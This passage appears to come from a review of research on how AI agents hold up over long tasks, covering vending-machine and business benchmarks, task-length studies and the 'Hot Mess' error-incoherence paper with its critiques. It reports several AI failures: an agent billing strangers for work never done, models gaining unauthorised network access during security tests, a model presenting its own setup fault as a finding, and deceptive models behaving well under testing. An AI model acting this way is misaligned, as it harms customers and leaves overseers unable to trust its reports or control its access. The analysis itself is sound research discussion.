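The lower averages in the table are harder to interpret. The older Grok 4.3 finished with $35 on average, which could mean that it gave up or that it traded badly all year. The cause is clearer for Claude Fable 5.2, which came only 12th and spent the year suspecting that it was taking a test, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. It recalled details from the original paper, took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap, placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and bargained weakly. Its suspicion was correct and it acted consistently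 on it, so the low profit reflects poor judgement about how to act in a test, not a loss of coherence.

Models still make small memory errors, but these evidently no longer grow into larger failures. Because models misremember prices all the time, Andon Labs calls a false price in an email to a supplier a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning shows that it invented the price deliberately.

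### Agents with real money

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines run by AI agents in the offices of AI companies and related firms. The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and took requests over Slack from customers, who could argue back. People did the physical work for a fee.

In Project Vend, Andon Labs and Anthropic had a model run a shop. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the model could research suppliers, handle requests, set prices and manage stock, but the first phase lost money because mistakes added up and customers could exploit its discounts. Giving in to a customer who wants a discount is mostly bad judgement, which can happen on the first day, rather than a loss of coherence over a long run. The second phase went better, but it introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and additional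 roles together, so nobody can say how much each helped.

Two tests in late 2026 asked agents to start businesses from nothing. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), each of seven leading models got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything, and one billed strangers for work it had never done. Almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours straight. GPT-4o mini had similarly got stuck waiting for the next day in the first Vending-Bench when the researchers removed the daily fee. This seems to be a loss of coherence, though a much less dramatic one than a message to the FBI, because an agent that sleeps through more than half of a three-day contest has stopped pursuing its goal.

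Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026, had three models start five businesses each. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rules as $1,000 per business, no human help and no unsolicited messages to possible customers. All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 because it did the least, selling nothing and spending little on advertising. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 sales and lost about $203 per business. Most new businesses run by people would probably also be losing money after three days, so the result is poor evidence of either incoherence or incompetence.

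### Success at four task lengths

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) measures how performance changes as tasks get longer. The researchers gave ten open-weight models three attempts at each of 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks into four groups by how long a person would need. The table shows success rates for four of the models.

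| Model | Up to 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 minutes to 2 hours | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 44.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| Average of all ten | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |

Scores on short tasks poorly predict scores on long ones. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B are practically tied on the shortest tasks but 20 points apart on the longest. GLM-4.5 Air drops from first place on the shortest tasks to fourth on the longest. Its lead on short tasks was within the margin of error, so only the later fall means much.

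The kind of work mattered more than how long the task would take a person. On a score that gives credit for partly finished tasks, software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. This fits the idea that dependent steps cause the decline. It also explains how the average could level off after 30 minutes.

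Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than p^t predicts because one error leads to another. They assume that tasks in the third group are about four times as long as those in the first, which predicts a 33% success rate for Qwen3 30B. Its actual rate was 22%. But measured by how long they take humans, tasks in the third group are at least six times as long as those in the first. A factor of six predicts 19%, so the shortfall disappears.

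They also found that GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing the first part of the task in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. Accumulated errors probably don't explain this difference, because an agent that fails at the start has had little time to make mistakes. As in Zhao's arithmetic chains, a longer task seems to be harder from the beginning.

The researchers also gave the agents a notepad whose contents the software added to every prompt. The notepad helped none of the ten models. The paper counts six as harmed, but two of those lost only 0.03 points on the partial-credit scale, the same as a model it labels neutral. The clear losses were for Kimi K2.5 (0.14), Mistral 24B (0.13), Qwen3 30B (0.08) and Mistral Nemo (0.06). Writing notes used up steps and rereading them used up tokens, both of which were limited in each run. The agents could also still see their earlier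 work, so the notes added little. A notepad might be more useful to an agent whose old context disappears.

The paper's most surprising claim is that the best models "melt down" most often: DeepSeek V3 did so in 19% of its runs on the longest tasks and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%. This is probably an artefact of how the paper detects a meltdown. It measures how varied the agent's last five tool calls are, using the entropy

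H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of those calls that went to tool i. A meltdown is a rise above 1.711 bits. Five calls split two, two and one among three tools give 1.52 bits, while five calls spread over four tools give 1.92. The alarm therefore goes off whenever an agent uses at least four different tools in five calls, which a competent agent might do when it lists a folder, reads a file, looks something up and runs a test. An agent stuck repeating one call scores zero. By this measure, o3-mini's 1,300 useless messages would not have counted as a meltdown.

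### Where long tasks break

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks step by step in four settings: websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. The paper reports more than 3,100 runs and plots success against task length for GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. Success on robot tasks declined steeply from the start. In the other three settings, success held up or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few extensions for web tasks and later for operating-system and database tasks.

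Much of that difference may come from how the researchers lengthened the tasks. For databases and operating systems, they added steps to a single task, such as one or two permission checks. For websites and the robot, they joined several tasks into one, so each extension added a whole task. Even with no loss of coherence, an agent that completes each task 70% of the time will complete three in a row only 34% of the time.

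To find out why runs failed, the researchers defined seven causes and had a language model assign one or more to each failed run. Some causes are failures of skill, such as misreading the instruction or planning the steps badly, and others are failures of coherence. In one example, an agent shopping online filters for new products, as instructed, but much later adds a renewed one to the basket. The instruction is still in its context but no longer affects what it does. The paper calls this catastrophic forgetting, and it is more troubling than ordinary forgetting because a larger context window wouldn't fix it.

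The paper concludes that planning and memory failures dominate long tasks, but its totals support only the claim about planning. Memory accounts for at most 27.5% of the attributed failures, the combined share of limited memory, catastrophic forgetting and false assumptions. The other 72.5% covers misread instructions, problems in the environment, bad plans and the accumulation of earlier errors, which again mixes failures of skill with failures of coherence.

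The labels are also somewhat uncertain. On 40 failed runs, two human experts agreed at 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model agreed with one human at 0.84. A model can't really be more accurate than the human labels used to check it, so the higher figure mainly shows that the model had learned how one person sorts failures.

### Sustained work in 2026

Newer agents have worked for much longer than any of these tests required. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that an AI worked for 19 days without human intervention in a single run on one of the largest tasks in MirrorCode, a coding benchmark, at a cost of $2,600. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 56% of the benchmark. A 19-day run is not necessarily a successful one, but it is far longer than Sonnet's worst run of the vending business, which lasted 18 simulated days and took only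 hours to simulate.

Games give cleaner evidence, because an early blunder can ruin everything that follows. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling at the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of their runs at the basic difficulty. In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 75.5% on multi-hour office tasks from investment banking, corporate law and consulting.

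Models still do badly on longer, messier projects. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks from multi-week projects whose facts are scattered over thousands of emails, chat messages and data files. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. This is a severe standard. If a task had 20 independent requirements and a model met each one 84% of the time, it would meet all 20 on about 3% of tasks. But strict marking cannot explain why no model met even half of the requirements on 31 of the tasks.

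### Epoch AI's own work as a test

Epoch AI gave models work that its staff do regularly and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises the first round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all the work the models produced.

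The examples mostly show poor judgement. Fable 5.1 had plenty of samples of Epoch AI's style and still drew a chart with too much information. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Like the agent that made the mistake about deliveries in Vending-Bench, it misread a fault in its own procedure as a fact about the world. But GPT-6 Astra stayed coherent, finished the job and handed in an orderly report with a wrong conclusion. A supervisor could more easily miss that error than the Vending-Bench agent's message to the FBI.

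Hong (2026) describes a second round, from November and with newer models, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble telling which findings mattered. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking an agent to review its own long run may not catch this kind of failure.

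Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work.

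## Whether long-run failures are random or consistent

An agent that fails a long task may fail it the same way every time or differently on each attempt. In the first Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's profits varied widely between runs, but most of the failed runs, across several models, began with the same mistake about a delivery date.

When an agent fails at random, a second attempt will often succeed, but testers may miss the fault before release. A consistent fault is easier to find in testing, but retrying won't avoid it. Some researchers also think this distinction can help predict the dangers of advanced AI, because a system pursuing a goal nobody intended should keep failing in similar ways, whereas a confused system's failures should vary.

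In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of models' error is random, how much is consistent, and how the balance changes as the work gets longer. They did the research in summer 2025 as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic and presented the paper at ICLR 2026.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Suppose a model answers the same multiple-choice question 30 times. The options are A, B, C and D, and A is right. We can write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, so the right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). The average of the 30 answers then gives the share of attempts that went to each option. The error splits into two parts:

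Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias² is the squared distance between the average answer and the right answer. Variance is the average squared distance between the individual answers and their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

If a model picks B every time, its average answer is (0, 1, 0, 0). Its bias² is 1 + 1 = 2, and its variance and error-incoherence are both zero. If a model spreads its answers evenly over B, C and D, its average answer is (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Its bias² is 1 + 3 × (⅓)² = 1.33, and its variance is 0.67. Both models are always wrong and have a total error of 2, but a third of the second model's error comes from variance.

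| Answers to one question (A is right) | Accuracy | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0% | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Evenly spread over B, C and D | 0% | 1.33 | 0.67 | 33% |
| Evenly spread over all four | 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| A 27 times, B three times | 90% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

Error-incoherence describes the kind of errors a model makes, not their number. The model with the highest error-incoherence is nearly always right, while a model that guesses blindly has an error-incoherence of only 50%.

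The arithmetic is simpler for work that a program marks as a pass or a fail. If a model passes a test with probability p, its error is 1 − p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence on that test is just p. For a set of tests, it is

Σ p(1 − p) / Σ (1 − p)

This is the chance that, if we pick one of the model's failures at random and run that test again, the model passes.

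For their main multiple-choice results, Hägele and colleagues use a version of this split based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. They found similar patterns with the squared version above.

In statistics, variance usually means how much predictions change when a model is retrained. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one trained model and vary the random sampling. For multiple-choice questions, they also vary the worked examples in the prompt, so some of what they count as variance may be a repeatable response to different examples rather than chance.

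### What the researchers tested

The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, all with reasoning switched on. Newer models have replaced all of them.

Two of the tests, GPQA (hard science questions) and MMLU (general knowledge), were multiple-choice. Each model answered each question 30 times, three times with each of ten different sets of worked examples. The commercial models gave a probability for every option instead of having to pick one, so their answers could show uncertainty.

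On SWE-bench, agents tried to fix each of 500 real bugs 30 times. An agent could exchange up to 250 messages and take up to an hour, and the researchers recorded which of the project's automatic tests its code passed.

The researchers also asked the model safety questions, such as how it would feel about being switched off, and collected 30 answers to each. Some versions were multiple choice and others were open-ended. The open-ended versions have no single right answer to measure bias against, so the researchers turned each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how much the 30 lists varied.

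### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The researchers sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, then divided them into equal groups. Error-incoherence was higher for the groups with longer reasoning, and on SWE-bench it rose with the number of actions. On SWE-bench, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose fastest, while o4-mini's started higher and rose more slowly. On GPQA, the Qwen3 models followed almost the same line whatever their size, even though the larger ones were more accurate.

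Open-ended answers to the safety questions also varied more when the model had reasoned for longer, with a few exceptions. In one example, Sonnet 4 switched between two options almost every time it answered a question about being disconnected. The researchers say they picked this example because it was among the most variable. They also left out the sets of multiple-choice safety questions that showed no noticeable trend, so the multiple-choice results are weaker support for a general pattern than the GPQA and SWE-bench results.

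For each question, they then split the attempts into those with less reasoning than the median and those with more. The two groups were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the group with longer reasoning. They found the same result on SWE-bench when they split the attempts by number of actions.

Developers can set a reasoning budget to control how much a model thinks before it answers. Larger budgets, by contrast, made the models more accurate on GPQA and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

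Averaging several answers lowered error-incoherence much more. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the number of answers in a group, while bias stayed the same. If half of a model's error is variance, averaging 32 answers cuts error-incoherence from 50% to 3% but total error only by about half. Voting can therefore help with scattered mistakes but not with mistakes that the answers share. Hägele and colleagues add that an agent often can't repeat its actions in the real world, because the earlier attempt has changed something.

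### Larger models

The results on model size are much less clear. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared models of different sizes. Larger models were more accurate in every group, and their errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 models did not show the rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

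The abstract of the "Hot Mess" paper says that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that this is selective, because in most experiments size made no difference or made errors more consistent. In a reply, Sohl-Dickstein, one of the "Hot Mess" researchers, counts three settings and finds that incoherence clearly rose with size or intelligence in two of them. But one of those two is an opinion survey, and the other uses tiny models trained for an artificial task. Results are mixed in the third, the only one with actual language models, so RobertM's reading is closer to what the language models did.

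Even a real rise in error-incoherence on hard questions could be a sign of improvement. Suppose a small model fails a test every time and a larger one passes it three times in ten. Error-incoherence rises from 0% to 30% because the larger model has started to succeed. In the Qwen3 results, accuracy improved most with model size on the hardest questions, so some of this effect probably occurred there.

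### Small models trained to imitate an optimiser

In the artificial task, the researchers trained small networks to copy an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical landscape. The landscape was a bowl in four dimensions:

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

Here b is the lowest point and A sets how steeply the sides curve. The curvature was 50 times greater in one direction than in another. The training data came from 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a typical language model. Each network then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, always continuing from its own previous output.

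Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, and their bias shrank much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

Some of this result may be built into the task. The networks ran at temperature zero, so the variance seems to come from the different starting points and not from chance. The optimiser they copied also takes fixed steps of 0.005, so it keeps stepping over the lowest point instead of settling there. A perfect copy's final positions would be scattered closely around that point, with almost no bias and a little variance. Its error-incoherence would be near 100%, even though it would be doing exactly what it was trained to do.

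RobertM makes a different objection, that the small networks have a large bias because they lack the skill to follow the path, not because they pursue a different goal. If either a lack of skill or a wrong goal can produce bias, a fall in bias doesn't show whether models acquire the right goal before the skill to pursue it.

### From a survey to industrial accidents

The idea behind the paper comes from *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), in which Sohl-Dickstein proposed that the more intelligent something is, the less its behaviour looks like the pursuit of a single goal. Sohl-Dickstein was arguing against the familiar fear that a highly intelligent AI would pursue a slightly wrong goal so single-mindedly that it would overpower everyone in its way. The essay gave people as an example, since they are intelligent but full of conflicting aims and self-defeating habits.

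The evidence was a small survey. Volunteers drew up a list of 60 AI models, living things, well-known people and organisations. Five people ranked them all by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Among AI models, living things and organisations, entries ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

*The Hot Mess of AI* reports this survey again next to the new experiments and builds a broader argument on them:

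1. Models' errors become less consistent as they reason longer or take more actions.
2. More capable models will get longer and harder work.
3. Greater capability does not reliably make errors more consistent.
4. When future models fail at such work, variance will therefore account for much of the failure.
5. Failures of that kind don't serve any stable goal, so they will look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

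Hägele and colleagues illustrate the conclusion with an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down. They infer that researchers should worry relatively more about badly specified goals and reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well in training.

They don't claim that all future failures will be random. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the developers wanted. When the objective is wrong, they expect the second part to dominate, because better training makes a model better at pursuing the wrong objective. They believe this mismatch hardly arose in their own tests, where the right answer was clear.

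The survey adds little support. It collected eleven people's opinions, and its question about coherence combined several ideas: whether something seems to maximise one fixed quantity, whether its goals are consistent, and whether it undermines itself. A person with a job, a family and three unrelated hobbies would score badly on the first without undermining themselves. One person who replied to the 2023 essay pointed out that raters may have rated things as more coherent because their behaviour is simple. An oak tree seems coherent, but it wouldn't pull a lever to get water when it is dry.

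The result for organisations may come from how people choose examples. An organisation can become well known by being clever or well coordinated, but rarely does if it is neither. Among well-known organisations, the two qualities will then seem negatively correlated even if they are unrelated in general. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* likewise calls the arguments reasonable but too weak to give the conclusions much support.

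### A technical term with an everyday meaning

Most of the dispute over the 2026 paper concerns the word "incoherence", which ordinarily describes an agent that contradicts itself or acts against its own aims. Under the paper's definition, an agent that closed its vending business and reported a $2 fee to the FBI in every run would have an error-incoherence of zero, while a model that gave the right answer 27 times out of 30 would have an error-incoherence of 90%.

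RobertM imagines a powerful system with very little variance and far less bias. Its error would be nearly all variance, but so small in total that the system would be very good at whatever it was doing. Sohl-Dickstein replies that this would still be a better position, because any wrong goal such a system pursued would vary over time and between copies.

One of the researchers agreed in the same discussion that the name had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The researchers have since revised their blog post and parts of the paper to say "error-incoherence". The same researcher added that the study did not cover how many errors a model makes or whether the errors within one run resemble each other. Long tasks often fail because an early mistake leads to many more like it.

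Another critic in the discussion points out that acting unpredictably can be the best strategy. The ideal rock-paper-scissors player chooses at random, and a good poker player bluffs unpredictably. This does not affect the results on GPQA or SWE-bench, where the researchers compare outcomes with a correct answer, however the agent reaches it. But it would matter for judging a system's goals by how much its actions vary.

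### Length or difficulty

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the rise in error-incoherence. One commenter on RobertM's critique calls the finding trivial, arguing that harder tasks produce more mistakes and that the share of random mistakes must grow unless the model also becomes more misaligned.

The conclusion does not follow, because mistakes can be consistent. A model that lacks a piece of knowledge may give the same wrong answer every time. Three invented sets of 100 pass-or-fail tasks show that greater difficulty can raise or lower error-incoherence.

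| | Always passes | Passes half the time | Always fails | Failure rate | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy set | 95 | 0 | 5 | 5% | 0% |
| Middling set | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40% | 25% |
| Hard set | 10 | 20 | 70 | 80% | 6% |

In these sets, it is highest on questions at the edge of the model's ability. If the questions with short reasoning are mostly easy and those with long reasoning are mostly borderline, difficulty could explain the measured rise without any separate effect of length. The rise also might not continue on even harder tasks.

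The researchers' best evidence that the finding is more than a difference between easy and hard questions is their comparison of short and long attempts at the same question, which holds difficulty fixed. On SWE-bench, error-incoherence was higher in long runs although average scores were similar. Under the pass-or-fail formula, this means the pass rates on individual tests must have been less extreme in the long runs. For example, short runs might always pass one test and always fail another, while long runs pass them 80% and 20% of the time. The average is 50% in both cases, but error-incoherence rises from 0% to 32%. So in longer runs, the model seems to fail some tests it would otherwise pass and pass some it would otherwise fail.

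This does not show that the extra length causes the variation, because the researchers did not choose which attempts would be long. A model that starts with an unpromising idea may reason for longer and then give one of several answers, in which case the poor start causes both the length and the variation. Some questions may also have only one plausible short argument but several plausible long ones.

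The reasoning budgets are the closest thing to an experiment on length, since the researchers set them directly. Larger budgets made errors slightly more consistent for most models, the opposite of what we would expect if length itself made errors more random. But a larger budget may also give a model more chances to check its work, so this result doesn't settle whether errors become more random when an agent has to take more steps.

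Hägele and colleagues did not test any mechanism, but they suggest that variance builds up over a run unless something corrects it. Accumulation alone isn't enough to explain the rise, because bias builds up too. If every step adds a random error with variance σ² and a steady error b, then after n steps

Error-incoherence = nσ² / (nσ² + n²b²) = σ² / (σ² + nb²)

Variance's share of the mean squared error falls as n grows. With b equal to a tenth of σ, it is 99% after one step, 50% after 100 and 9% after 1,000. Similarly, over a long voyage, a slightly faulty compass contributes more to a ship's error than the waves do. Variance can dominate over long runs only if small differences between runs grow, as they do when two runs of an agent select different lists of customers and base all their later work on them. Agents do behave this way, but some of their mistakes are consistent across runs.

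METR's data give a rough check on much longer work. Near its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed the mixed tasks half the time, about two-thirds of its failures were on tasks it never passed, and its error-incoherence was about 17%. These figures are approximate because METR makes few attempts per task, and they can't show a trend because they cover only one length. Most of those failures were repeatable, but when models received a task in pieces over several messages, their results varied widely between runs. How random the failures are seems to depend more on the kind of work than on its length alone.

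### Wrong answers and wrong goals

It is harder to argue from inconsistent answers that a model has no goals. A model that always picks the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has a misconception rather than a hidden aim. On GPQA, MMLU and SWE-bench, bias and variance both mostly measure what a model can't do. The safety questions are more relevant to goals, but they only record what a model says about being switched off, rather than how it acts when someone tries to switch it off.

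RobertM adds that the paper overlooks models that deceive their testers. Sohl-Dickstein answers that such a model would keep producing the same unwanted outcome, so its failures would count as bias. That is true if someone measures those failures where the model misbehaves. But as RobertM notes, a deceptive model would behave well during the test, and any errors it made there would be ordinary mistakes.

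A serious failure that happens only in rare situations would hardly change error-incoherence anyway. If a model answers each of 999 questions correctly 27 times out of 30, as in the last row of the first table, adding one question that it gets wrong the same way every time lowers error-incoherence from 90% to 89%. If the 999 are trivia and the added question is about whether the model should copy itself to an outside server, the average hides the most serious failure.

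Accidents can also be consistent. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the internet. This looks much more like an industrial accident than deliberate wrongdoing. Yet a model given the same false information may well do the same thing every time, which would be bias in the decomposition. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. The search gives some idea of how rare such incidents are, but testing whether they are random would require putting the same model in the same situation many times.

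*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that even the inconsistent failures have different causes. An agent may have read an important fact and lost track of it, never looked for it, or had it in view and chosen badly. The essay proposes repeating the failed runs with the fact placed just before the decision. If the failure disappears, the agent had lost track of the fact. If it disappears only when the agent gets an explicit chance to ask for more information, the agent had failed to look. Failures that remain would point to a problem with the model's values. The essay predicts that lost information causes most failures in long runs, but it reports no results. The tests would still be better evidence about goals than the share of variance is, because each test changes a possible cause and shows whether the failure goes away.

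### Dangerous without being consistent

In a reply to the 2023 essay, Gwern argues that advanced systems would not be safe even if they turned out to be messy, because strong agents harm weak ones all the time without being more coherent. An amoeba pursues its few aims more consistently than a person does, yet a person with a bottle of bleach kills millions of amoebas without thinking about them. Another reply suggests multiplying a system's intelligence by its coherence to get its overall competence. By that measure, if intelligence grows tenfold while coherence halves, competence still grows fivefold.

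Several critics also doubt that AI will stay messy, since companies train their models to finish long projects and customers prefer models that can. Sohl-Dickstein replies that this training reduces the total number of errors but does not target the balance between bias and variance. Both points can be true. METR's time horizons show that models have become much better at long tasks, but the errors that remain could still be mostly random.

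In the discussion of RobertM's critique, David Johnston makes a more modest case for the paper. He argues that a system with strong general abilities and a wrong goal would have little reason to fail at random, so if capable models do fail at random, that counts slightly against the idea that AI will be such a system. Johnston would call the results "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be confused more often than it schemes. That seems about right, since the experiments used short questions, software repairs and very small networks.

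Inconsistency would offer some protection against harm that takes many coordinated steps. If a system had a 90% chance of following the same harmful plan at each step, and one lapse ruined the plan, it would complete 100 steps about 0.003% of the time. Inconsistency would offer almost no protection against harm that takes a single step, such as deleting a database.

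## Reliability when mistakes are costly

An agent that deletes a test copy of a database wastes a few minutes, but one that runs the same command on the live copy can halt a business. People who worry about AI in high-stakes work often confuse the claim that an error does more harm when the stakes are high with the claim that a model makes more errors when the stakes are high.

Reliability matters more when mistakes are costly, almost by definition, because the expected loss is the error rate multiplied by the cost of an error. If an agent sends one payment in a thousand to the wrong account and can't recover the money, the average loss is 5 cents per payment when the payments are $50 and $500 when they are $500,000, even though the agent is equally reliable in both cases.

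The claim that models make more errors when the stakes are high needs evidence. Stakes can affect a model only through the text in its context or through the task itself. High-stakes tasks are often longer or more complex, and a model may do worse on them for those reasons alone. A direct test has to keep the task the same and change only what the model reads about the consequences.

### The same task with higher stakes

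In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave five models the same hard questions with and without additions such as a plea that the question was very important to the user's career, a threat to punch the model, or an offer of a trillion dollars. Each model answered 198 GPQA science questions and 100 engineering questions, each 25 times per version of the prompt.

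On GPQA, only five of the 40 comparisons with the plain prompt were statistically significant, and the effects were generally small. On the engineering questions, ten were significant. Both Gemini models did much worse on the engineering questions after an email threatening to shut the model down, because they responded to the email instead of the question. But a story about a mother's cancer treatment raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by nearly ten points, so stated stakes did not reliably help or hurt performance.

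The study also reports swings of up to 36 points on individual questions, but chance could explain many of these. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 25 attempts with identical prompts will differ by 36 points or more once or twice in a hundred comparisons. The study made thousands of comparisons.

Other tests also found little effect. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026), an instruction in capitals to think carefully changed a model's accuracy in sorting tweets and complaints by about a point at most. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) had models bet a fictional currency on their answers, which raised accuracy slightly but not significantly. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) showed models the consequences in tasks about tax, medical claims and water damage, and measured how often they overstepped the task's limits. The rate rose in eight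 comparisons, stayed flat in seven and fell in six.

Stakes may matter more when the task is a judgement than when it has a fixed answer. *Context Over Content* (2026) added one sentence about consequences to an AI judge's instructions without changing the material it judged. The judge became more lenient when high scores would release a model to millions of users, although we might expect those stakes to make it stricter.

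Some research on "pressure" tests the effect of harder tasks rather than higher stakes. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) found that agents planning trips met fewer of the user's requirements when the task was longer or the tools were faulty.

The evidence that high stakes make models err more is thin. The evidence against it is also thin, because most of these tests use short questions and the largest test used models that are now obsolete.

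### Decisions in medicine, law and finance

Professional decisions test the effect of stakes more realistically than trillion-dollar tips do. In *ContextAdapt*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026) used 24 professional and regulatory documents to write scenarios about honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security. The right action depends on the profession. For example, a doctor may sometimes withhold information that would seriously harm the patient, but a lawyer may never knowingly mislead a court.

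Twelve models answered each of 107 scenarios ten times. They averaged 95.9% for recommending the right action, with half marks for hedged answers. They gave the right professional reason much less often, in 26% to 77% of answers depending on the model. A model that reaches the right answer without the rule behind it may fail in less typical cases.

A separate set of 144 scenarios varied the stakes while keeping the correct action the same. Scores in the low- and high-stakes versions differed by 10.3 points on average, while naming the profession or changing the model's role had little effect. The effect of stakes was very uneven, with severe failures in some cases. Stakes can therefore change what a model recommends even when the professional rule stays the same, but the average gap does not show that higher stakes generally make models worse. All three graders were among the twelve models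 tested, although they did not know which model had written each answer.

These were single decisions, and a model that gives good advice on one confidentiality question may still lose track of a case file. The nearest evidence on extended work comes from tests that were not designed to vary the stakes. Mercor's office tasks cover investment banking and corporate law, and DELEGATE-52 includes an accounting ledger, but we can't tell from either set of results how often a professional would have made the same mistakes.

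### When a wrong answer is worse than none

It is only partly good news if a model's error rate stays the same regardless of the stakes. A careful accountant who learns that a mistake would ruin the client checks again or declines to answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models become more cautious in this way.

A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and declining to answer scored zero. The prompt stated the penalty, which ranged from 0 to 100. If a model has a probability c of being right, answering earns on average

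c − (1 − c)λ

This is positive only if c is greater than λ / (1 + λ). A model should therefore answer only if it is more than 50% sure when the penalty is 1, 91% sure when it is 10, and 99% sure when it is 100.

The models almost never declined to answer, even at the highest penalties for wrong answers, and their accuracy and stated confidence barely changed. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made no real difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, only 26% of GPT-5-mini's choices to answer or decline were consistent with its stated confidence when the penalty was 10 or more.

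The researchers then had software apply the formula to each model's stated confidence. This reduced the losses of all ten models on that exam, and GPT-5-mini's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But none of the ten reached zero, the score a system would get by declining every question. Their confidence was far too high for the formula to work well. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was 85% sure on average, and its stated confidence missed its accuracy by 73 points.

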